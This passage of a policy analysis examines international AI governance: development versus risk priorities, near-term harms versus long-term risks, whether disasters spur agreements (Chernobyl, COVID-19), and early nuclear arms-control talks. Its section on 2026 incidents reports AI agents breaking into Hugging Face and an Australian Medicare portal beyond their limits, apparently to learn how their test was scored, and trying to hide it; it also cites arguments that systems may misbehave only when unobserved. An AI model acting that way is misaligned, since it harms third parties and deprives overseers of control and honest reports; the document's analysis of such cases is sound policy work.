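If this view is right, poorer states are likely to vote for resolutions that address AI risks alongside funding, training and access, and to abstain on or try to amend resolutions that only restrict the technology. Offers of computing power should also win more of their votes than briefings about loss of control. If the main obstacle is instead that governments don't understand the risks, briefings should win more votes than offers, so a resolution with a serious offer attached would help to show which explanation is right.

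Attendance should follow the same pattern, with ministers travelling to meetings about access and sending junior staff, or nobody, to meetings about frontier testing. The Geneva turnout fits this, but the Dialogue covered both subjects, so the turnout can't show which one drew the attendees. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization fits less well. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, but Tanner and colleagues report that few of the participants were African, even though China presented it as a way to help countries build their own AI. African governments that stayed out may have doubted that it would deliver anything.

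A negotiated text that mentions both the benefits and the risks of AI is weak evidence of governments' priorities. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found both in UN resolutions and even in the Bletchley Declaration. Provisions on money, exemptions and deadlines are better evidence. Governments that put development first would probably bargain hard over who pays and how long poorer countries have to comply, and accept general language about severe risks without much argument.

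The view would be hard to defend if governments received the computing power and training they had asked for and still showed no interest in severe risks. The same would be true if some of the poorest states began to demand limits on advanced AI while their own needs were still unmet, as the Maldives did with emissions.

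## Whether near-term harms draw attention to long-term risks or away from them

Even governments with little interest in the risk of losing control of AI are often willing to act against deepfakes, fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. Some people who worry about severe risks hope that a ministry that starts with deepfakes will go on to harder problems, while others fear that it will stop there. In 2023 many critics worried instead that talk of human extinction would lead governments to neglect the people AI was already harming.

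### What the two labels run together

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters:

- *Capabilities*: whether today's systems cause the problem, or only much more advanced ones would.
- *Impacts*: whether society feels the effects at once or much later.
- *Certainty*: how well people understand the problem, and how much of it is speculation.
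- *Extremity*: how large the harm could be.

All four are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, algorithms already in use could worsen inequality in ways that last for generations.

AI-aided cyberattacks don't fit neatly under either near-term harms or long-term risks. Attackers can use existing models, the damage is immediate, and nobody doubts that such attacks happen. Yet an attack that shut down a country's hospitals or power grid would be severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8 per cent of the experts chose them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which was both a cyberattack and a failure to keep AI systems within their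 limits.

The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which few experts expected it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon. Their actual disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. Officials make a similar mistake when they take "long-term" to mean that the work can wait.

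### Competition, foundation or substitute

Attention to either near-term harms or long-term risks may use up the attention available for the other. Cobb and Elder's account of crowded agendas makes this plausible. If leaders at a summit have only an hour for AI, they might spend it on present harms, which have victims whom voters can see and journalists can interview, and leave loss of control for the next summit. The reverse could also happen if a dramatic warning about extinction left no time to discuss biased software.

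Near-term harms can draw attention away from long-term risks only if the two compete for the same limited resources. Two days before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain's Home Office held a separate event on AI-generated child abuse imagery, which produced a joint statement backed by the American, German and Australian governments. A different department was organising the summit, so the child protection work probably took little away from it. The two subjects would compete more directly for space in a leaders' communiqué or money from the same budget.

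Another possibility is that near-term rules give governments a foundation. A law against a present harm needs definitions, inspectors and some way to get information from companies. When more capable systems arrive, legislators can tighten that law instead of starting again. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that researchers were wrong to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper argument unsettled. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) identified audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as two areas where this might work.

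Some rules for near-term harms help more than others with long-term risks. Checking hiring software for bias doesn't teach inspectors how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. But a duty to report serious incidents and a right to inspect models before release would help against both kinds of harm.

Rules on near-term harms could also become a substitute for stricter ones. A government under pressure from public alarm about AI might adopt a popular, easy measure, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes, and then say that it has acted. The pressure would drop, and officials who wanted to go further would lose their best argument, although nobody had done anything about the severe risks. Psychologists have described a similar habit in individuals, who often take one step against a danger and then stop worrying about it.

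Each of these possibilities should produce different evidence. If the constraint is limited attention, interest in severe risks should fall as soon as present harms get more attention, even if no rules pass. If near-term rules are a substitute for rules on severe risks, that interest should fall after the near-term rules pass. If near-term rules are a foundation, rules on severe risks should appear later as amendments to them, or in the work of the same offices.

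### The critics of 2023

Two public appeals in 2023 set off the argument about distraction. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter warning of digital minds that even their creators could not reliably control. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI ethicists objected, and Sætra and Danaher collected some of their replies.

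Ryan Calo, a law professor, said that if AI threatened humanity, it did so by speeding up inequality, the decline of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. He wanted people to work on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these problems were "actually happening". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the conclusion of *Nature*'s editors that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

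Others suspected the signatories' motives. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and ethics, called the May statement "regulatory interference" and suggested its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation. The linguist Emily Bender said people who worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those who worked on present harms. Experiments that test whether attention is scarce can't show whether a company chief who warns of extinction is sincere.

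*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version of the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper responds that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that investment doesn't obviously make anyone ignore present harms. It accepts, however, that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead.

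Some later critics have been milder. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they also took long-term risks seriously. They objected to extreme claims of salvation or doom, which they thought weakened the governance of AI.

Sætra and Danaher answered the critics by pointing to ordinary risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its whole business becomes unsustainable, and competent managers do both. They can also acknowledge a risk and decide to tolerate it for now. Sætra and Danaher accepted that the critics would have a real case if regulators' attention were scarce, but they had no data on whether it was.

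### Experiments with the public

The best data so far come from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content rather than tone.

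Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the same headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

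One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop (its estimate was slightly positive), so the earlier result may well have been chance.

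Reading five headlines once is not much like following the news for a year. Rating scales also let people call every risk serious, while a minister with limited time has to choose among them. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' worry that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. For diplomacy, it matters at least as much how attention to present harms affects concern about extinction, and the evidence on that is thinner. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. In their message tests, concern about AI rose more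 when people heard about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Several of them work for advocacy or campaign organisations, which have a professional interest in messages that work. More importantly, a voter who worries about AI because of her job may want retraining and have no opinion on whether advanced models can be controlled.

Still, many people seem to worry about both near-term harms and long-term risks. GZERO Media (2026) reported on an international poll in which lost jobs, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears.

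### What officials and legislators attend to

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the distraction debate, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The institutional question matters for diplomacy because voters don't directly set summit agendas.

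The closest experiment with politicians is older, from late 2021. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices on behalf of an AI think tank. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and a control group got only background about the organisation. The emails also differed in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. One story, described in Schiff and Schiff (2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another was about the rivalry between the United States and China.

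In an experiment that sent messages to legislators' offices, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent compared with the control messages. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, so a single wrongful arrest can hold politicians' attention as well as great-power rivalry can. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to start from present harms. But engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, and no message was about loss of control. Each office also received only one kind of message, so the experiment can't show whether interest in one subject reduces interest in another.

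*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of people closer to foreign policy. The respondents, surveyed between April and July 2026, were 111 American national security practitioners, of whom 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. Asked for the top three threats from advanced AI, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 51 per cent automated disinformation, but only 39 per cent included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. Yet their median estimate of the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

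These practitioners evidently put misuse first without dismissing loss of control. This seems inconsistent with the idea that present harms stop officials from thinking about severe risks. But the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, so people already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. Officials can also consider a risk serious without working on it. Respondents said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of loss of control.

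Near-term harms and long-term risks both seem to lose attention to economics and geopolitical rivalry more than to each other. Daniel Schiff, who co-ran the email experiment, also studied the emerging US policy agenda on AI. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, his paper on the子 subject, found that policymakers paid little attention to events and indicators that raised social and ethical concerns, compared with economic and geopolitical ones. Other crises also compete for attention. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that AI was not an immediate focus for many because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen".

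In at least one case, work on severe risks has directly displaced work on a near-term harm, as critics feared in 2023. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it dropped bias from the institute's work and kept the severe dangers. Unlike survey respondents, an institute with a fixed staff has to choose between them.

### Commitments that grew from present harms

If rules on present harms lead to rules on severe risks, some international texts on present harms should already cover loss of control. The table compares texts on child abuse imagery, military use of AI and security incidents with two broader texts. Some are binding and others are only promises.

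| Text | Main harms addressed | Whether it covers loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement at the Home Office event (2023) | AI-generated child abuse imagery | No |
| G7 declaration on minors (2026) | Abuse imagery, unsuitable chatbots | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Failures and misuse of military systems | In part |
| Lima understanding (2024) | AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons | Only by keeping the decision with people |
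| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Threats to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not by name |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Unsafe, biased or manipulative uses of AI | Yes, in rules for general-purpose models |
| US-China incident channel (2026) | AI incidents that threaten national security | Unclear |

The texts on child abuse imagery have won agreement easily, probably because hardly any government wants to defend the material, but they have not led to broader agreements on AI. The remedies are laws against making and sharing the images, and filters that stop models from producing them. Little of this helps a government judge whether a developer can control an advanced system.

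Military texts come closer. The Political Declaration, an American initiative that more than fifty governments have endorsed, asks states to be able to switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Commanders want this because a drone that doesn't respond to commands is a danger to its own side, and they can support it without having a view on superintelligence. But the declaration isn't binding, and it covers armed forces rather than the companies that build the most capable models.

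The AI Act is the clearest case of a law on near-term harms that expanded to cover long-term risks. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for areas such as hiring and policing. Sætra and Danaher thought this approach was too crude to capture every risk. During the negotiations, legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, and the success of ChatGPT made these a central issue. The preamble to the final Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks. Companies that sign the 2025 code of practice agree to assess loss of control and three other severe risks.

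The existing framework remained usable, but legislators expanded it only after the shock of a new product. The EU also has a parliament, a court and a permanent staff who can propose amendments, and most international bodies have nothing comparable. The Council of Europe convention at least provides for regular meetings of its members, who can consider adding to it.

G7 leaders had already lost interest in severe risks by the Alberta summit in 2025. When they adopted a declaration on children in 2026 and left out the Hiroshima process, near-term harms seemed to have displaced long-term risks on their agenda. The declaration can't have caused the earlier loss of interest, although it may have made the omission less embarrassing.

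Substitution may be more common with promises than with laws. Schiff found that broad statements about AI ethics often fail to become specific policies in the United States, because the solutions are technically difficult, people disagree about the values involved, or agencies lack the power to act. A statement that never becomes a rule leaves nothing to build on, but ministers can still cite it as proof that they have acted. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, or IPU (2025), reported recommendations to parliaments from a conference of legislators that could draw attention either to long-term risks or away from them. They deal with misinformation, bias, privacy and public education, but also urge each parliament to develop an AI strategy, to which severe risks could later be added.

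Texts that began with severe risks have also covered present harms. The Bletchley Declaration names bias and privacy as well as problems of control, and the G7's Hiroshima code deals with misleading content as well as biological threats. The extinction warnings of 2023 therefore did not crowd present harms out of what governments have signed. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, had raised both kinds of risk in his speech to the UN General Assembly six weeks before Bletchley. He started with teenagers hacking bank accounts and criminals using deepfakes, then moved on to systems that might surpass human intelligence and defy human understanding. But Britain already wanted a summit on advanced AI, so the present harms helped to explain its position and were not the reason for it.

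The US-China incident channel could connect concerns about near-term harms and long-term risks without anyone having to argue about the latter. If the governments define an incident by the damage it does, a break-in to a foreign network will count whether a criminal using AI or an AI agent acting without instructions carries it out. If they define it by the attacker's intent, they may leave out break-ins that nobody intended.

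## Whether governments act only after a disaster

Many people who follow AI policy doubt that governments will make advanced AI a priority until it has visibly harmed someone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a common form of this prediction, in which a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", persuades governments to cooperate and put safety ahead of speed. Writers on AI risk call such an event a *warning shot*, whether it does real damage or only shows what damage is possible.

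Governments sometimes act before a disaster. They signed the first ozone treaty in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. A near miss can also be enough, as when the Cuban missile crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline. But disasters clearly help some agreements along, so it matters what kind of rules they produce and how fast.

### Too late, or the wrong response

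Even if a disaster would prompt governments to act, they may then have too little time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, so governments that started only once extremely capable systems arrived would not finish in time. It recommends writing emergency plans beforehand, including plans for a loss of control.

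*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that if warning shots have to happen, it is better that they happen early, when they are easier to contain and people have longer to work out what went wrong. If the first serious one comes shortly before much more capable systems, governments will have little time to respond. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems improve, even if developers have not solved the underlying problem, because a system that understands its situation well might misbehave only when people are unlikely to stop it. A few years without incidents would then reassure governments even though the problem remained.

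A disaster could also make the race worse. *Strategic Preemption* models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. In an invented example, leading is worth 100, following is worth 0, and each side expects to lose 50 from a possible catastrophe. The leader then gets 50 and the follower −50. If a smaller disaster raises the expected loss to 90, the leader gets 10 and the follower −90. Both are worse off, but leading is still worth 100 more than following, so neither has less reason to want the lead. If a state also trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the smaller disaster gives it an extra reason to hurry.

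Fear did more good in the earlier example of two states choosing between racing and restraint, because both could hold back and avoid the accident. In *Strategic Preemption*, the race continues whatever a state does, and each state compares leading with following. Which model fits better after a real disaster would depend on whether each government thought the other might stop. *Strategic Preemption* allows that a severe enough warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the damage they cause.

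### What followed Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced it only two days later, after instruments at a Swedish plant had picked up the fallout. On 26 September, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other sets out how states can request and provide help in a nuclear emergency. The notification convention entered into force a month later.

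The fallout explains much of this speed. Governments across Europe had to decide whether people could safely drink milk or eat vegetables, with very little information from Moscow. Almost all of them could imagine needing an earlier warning next time. On 5 May the G7 leaders called for a convention, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, himself proposed a system of prompt notification.

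They could also take the idea to an existing institution, the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 and included both superpowers. It had already published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on exchanging information about accidents in 1985. Experts turned this material into two draft treaties in about four weeks that summer. The proposal was ready before most politicians wanted it, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest.

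The conventions also required very little. No country had to close a reactor or admit an inspector. States have considerable room to judge whether an accident could matter abroad and so must be reported, and reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary. A government could sign without expecting to spend much money or give up any plans.

States did not agree on rules for running reactors safely until 1994. Those with large nuclear industries regarded safety as a national responsibility and did not want outsiders setting standards for them. The politics changed when the Soviet bloc collapsed and Western governments began to worry about the old Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe. An IAEA conference supported a safety convention in 1991, and states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It requires each party to maintain a national regulator and to submit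 reports that the other parties review, but it has no penalties and few detailed technical standards.

So the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, followed by the end of the Cold War, produced a system of peer review after eight years. The Fukushima accident in 2011 added little. Switzerland responded by proposing a stricter binding rule on reactor design, but in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration that was not legally binding.

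If AI followed this pattern, a disaster would quickly lead to a duty to warn other countries, but rules about building the technology would come much later. An eight-year wait for those rules would be a serious problem because AI develops quickly. ChatGPT was less than four years old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What followed COVID-19

COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted daily life in nearly every country, yet the treaty it prompted is still unfinished. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate it and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Countries cannot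 sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to a WHO announcement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

Nearly seven years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, the WHO pandemic agreement still binds no country. Negotiators missed their first deadline for finishing its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text. Three more rounds are due between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that the target is still May 2027.

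Much of the dispute is about whether countries that share a virus can count on getting anything in return. Buder (2026) recounts in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that more than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025 that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable duties. The European Union and other industrialised countries answered that contracts covering every user from the earliest stage of research could slow that research and burden small companies. The Assembly has since told the negotiators to develop legally binding contracts, but states still disagree about their terms.

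They also disagree about who should hold the samples and data. Buder explains that under the African countries' proposal, countries that supply pathogens would keep control of them, and users would get access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU would rather connect existing laboratories and databases through shared rules. Developed countries want researchers to be able to consult genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. A company could then use a sequence to develop a vaccine without the supplying country finding out.

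Even some definitions remain open. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that delegates at the September round discussed which pathogens have "pandemic potential" but have not settled whether the definition should exclude influenza viruses. They also discussed who would sit on an advisory group and to whom it would report. Several delegates told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

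This case had two of the features that seemed to help after Chernobyl, a danger that crossed borders and an established agency to host the talks, but they evidently weren't enough. The pandemic agreement requires much more of governments than the notification convention did, because it affects who gets scarce medicines and who profits from them. The disaster also made the bargaining more bitter, because poorer countries had watched richer ones buy up the first vaccines and wanted a guarantee that it would not happen again.

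The comparison is a little unfair to the health negotiators, however, because states already had a duty to notify each other before COVID-19. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, states revised the International Health Regulations in 2005 to require prompt reports of health emergencies that might spread abroad. The negotiators who met after COVID-19 still had to settle the commitments that required states to give something up. Seen this way, the nuclear and health cases are quite similar. In both, states agreed fairly soon to warn each other but took much longer to agree on commitments that required sacrifices.

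But a duty to warn does not guarantee a good warning. Many governments complained that China was slow to share information in the first weeks of COVID-19, even though the regulations already applied.

### Three AI incidents in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 allow a first test of the claim on AI itself.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew official attention in the spring for its hacking abilities. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported on 14 May that it had exposed major weaknesses in software and that banks and other companies were making urgent repairs. While Trump was in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from dangerous groups outside government. He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. Lawder presents Mythos as background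 to the talks, which is weaker evidence that it prompted them than a statement from an official would be.

Hugging Face was attacked on 11–13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. An investigation published on 26 August by METR, which tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how their test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents tried to hide what they had done. No human attacker had told them to break in, so this was a small but real case of people losing control of AI systems.

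Official reactions were mostly investigations and speeches. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported that Amodei called for several international agreements at the Security Council meeting on 23 September, including a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and standards for testing new models. The meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of development.

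Speaking on the sidelines of the General Assembly the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the third incident. According to RMF24, an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to a portal holding statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The intrusion happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only three months later.

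The table scores the incidents against Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event, with Chernobyl for comparison.

| Criterion | Chernobyl | Mythos | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Partly: a product announcement, not an accident | Yes | Yes, though disclosed late |
| Relatively rare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the second such case in the news |
| Harmful, or a sign of future harm | Both | A sign of future harm | Both, with limited actual harm | Mainly a sign of future harm |
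| Concentrated in a place or community | At first, before the fallout spread | No, the software was in use almost everywhere | Yes, one company | Yes, one government system |
| Public and officials learn together | Roughly, outside the Soviet Union | Unclear | Roughly, for the breach; its cause emerged later | No, the government told the public |

The attack on Hugging Face meets the criteria best. Mythos resembles an alarming scientific report more than an accident, because it revealed weaknesses that were already there. The Medicare intrusion does not meet the timing criterion, but it is the closest to Chernobyl in one respect, because an American company's mistake reached another country's public system and other governments could easily imagine the same happening to them.

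However, none of these incidents had an effect on the scale of Chernobyl's, which forced people to throw away milk. And no agency had draft rules ready, as the IAEA did in 1986. Several incidents in a row may still have more effect than any single one, as DeLeo and colleagues' account suggests.

### Whether the incidents caused the September agreement

On 25 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the White House announced the AI dialogue with China and the incident channel. The dates only partly support the idea that the attack frightened the two governments into acting.

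| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea, and AI features as a promising area for cooperation |
| 6 May 2026 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that the two governments are considering an official AI dialogue led on the American side by Bessent |
| 13–15 May | Beijing summit |
| 19 May | China's foreign ministry says that the leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between governments on AI |
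| June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 20 September | Bessent proposes that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents |
| 23 September | Albanese discloses the Medicare intrusion |
| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the incident channel |

The attack cannot have caused the decision to hold a dialogue, because the spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described that decision almost two months earlier, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). While in Beijing, Trump had also already invited Xi to the White House for September, according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. The American fact sheet, as The Korea Times quotes it, refers to the "next exchange", which suggests that officials regarded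 the talks as already under way.

The incident channel is harder to judge, because some of the thinking behind it is older than the attack. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Trump's diplomatic team hoped to create a formal way of communicating about AI, and an analysis by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that called for a working channel for incident notification. It also lists three risks that the two governments were considering in May, according to the *Wall Street Journal*: failures or loss of control of the most capable models, autonomous weapons that behave in uncontrolled ways, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models.

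But in Beijing, Bessent emphasized a different risk. He described a protocol meant to keep models out of the wrong hands, which would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents. *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (Arab48, 2026) reports that by September he was naming both uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks the two sides had discussed. This is the best evidence that the July attack changed what the governments talked about, but it isn't strong, because the May list already included loss of control and Bessent may simply not have mentioned it in his interview.

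Bessent made the proposal three days before the Medicare disclosure, so the disclosure almost certainly didn't prompt it. The intrusion itself could have done so only if American officials already knew about it privately. The disclosure could still have made the final agreement a little easier to reach, but there is no sign that it did.

Mythos could have played a role, since it came before the Beijing summit and fitted Bessent's concern about criminals and terrorists. But Biden and Xi had agreed on AI talks in 2023, and the Busan meeting took up the subject again before Anthropic revealed the model. At most, Mythos gave the two governments a more urgent reason to resume talks they had already tried.

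The order of events can rule out a cause that came too late, but it can't show that an earlier event was the cause, since officials might have done the same thing anyway. The May plan doesn't prove that they would have acted without the July attack. The first official dialogue, in 2024, never reached a second round, and Briefs' *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026) reports that the Beijing trip ended without a formal AI framework or working group. Without the attack, the new dialogue might have lapsed too. A draft of the protocol from before July would settle much of this. If it already included notice of incidents, the attack probably added little except urgency.

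Other governments' responses offer a rough comparison. They could all read about the attack on Hugging Face, and several heard the company's chief executive describe it at the Security Council, but the only new agreement came from the United States and China, which already had talks under way and a summit scheduled. These two countries also have the most advanced AI companies, so they might have acted first anyway. A serious incident when they had no summit planned would be a clearer test.

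## Whether rivals can negotiate over a technology they are racing to build

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but neither has offered to limit what its companies build. The early history of nuclear weapons is probably the best evidence on whether rivals can agree to such limits. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over the bomb within a year of Hiroshima, while both were working on it. The first attempt failed completely, and the agreements they later reached were much narrower than the first plans.

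### The first resolution and the Acheson-Lilienthal report

The first resolution the United Nations passed was about the atomic bomb. The General Assembly adopted *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* on 24 January 1946 by 47 votes to none. The Assembly's minutes show that Britain submitted it on behalf of six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegate called it "the first important act of the joint efforts of the United Nations", according to an official report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

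The resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protect states that complied from those that cheated. The commission was to work in stages, so that success at each would create the confidence to start the next. Governments have never given a UN body a comparable mandate for advanced AI.

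The American government then needed its own position. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and four other consultants wrote one, published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* shows that they thought it unrealistic to rely on a promise not to use atomic weapons, and did not believe that inspectors alone could make such a promise reliable. Giving the Authority sole control would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because inspectors could treat any national uranium mine as a violation without having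 to work out its purpose.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the plan called for the Authority to spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be left far behind if the system collapsed. The consultants admitted that their plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, but they expected it to end anyway. They also planned for the Authority to supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but no such fuel exists.

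### Baruch's terms and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan in several places. He presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

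| Term | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous activities and licenses the rest | None by an international body |
| Inspection | Supports international ownership | Supports international ownership, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | A committee under the Security Council |
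| Sanctions | Early warning, so that other states can respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

Soviet officials had reasons to object to every term the Americans proposed. On ownership, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that the United States would in practice control any international authority, because it and its allies dominated the UN.

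Inspection was more dangerous for Moscow than for Washington. The survey would have revealed where the Soviet Union had uranium before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both first. Maps of Soviet facilities would also have helped anyone planning to bomb them, and several American generals and well-known writers argued for a preventive attack while only the United States had the bomb.

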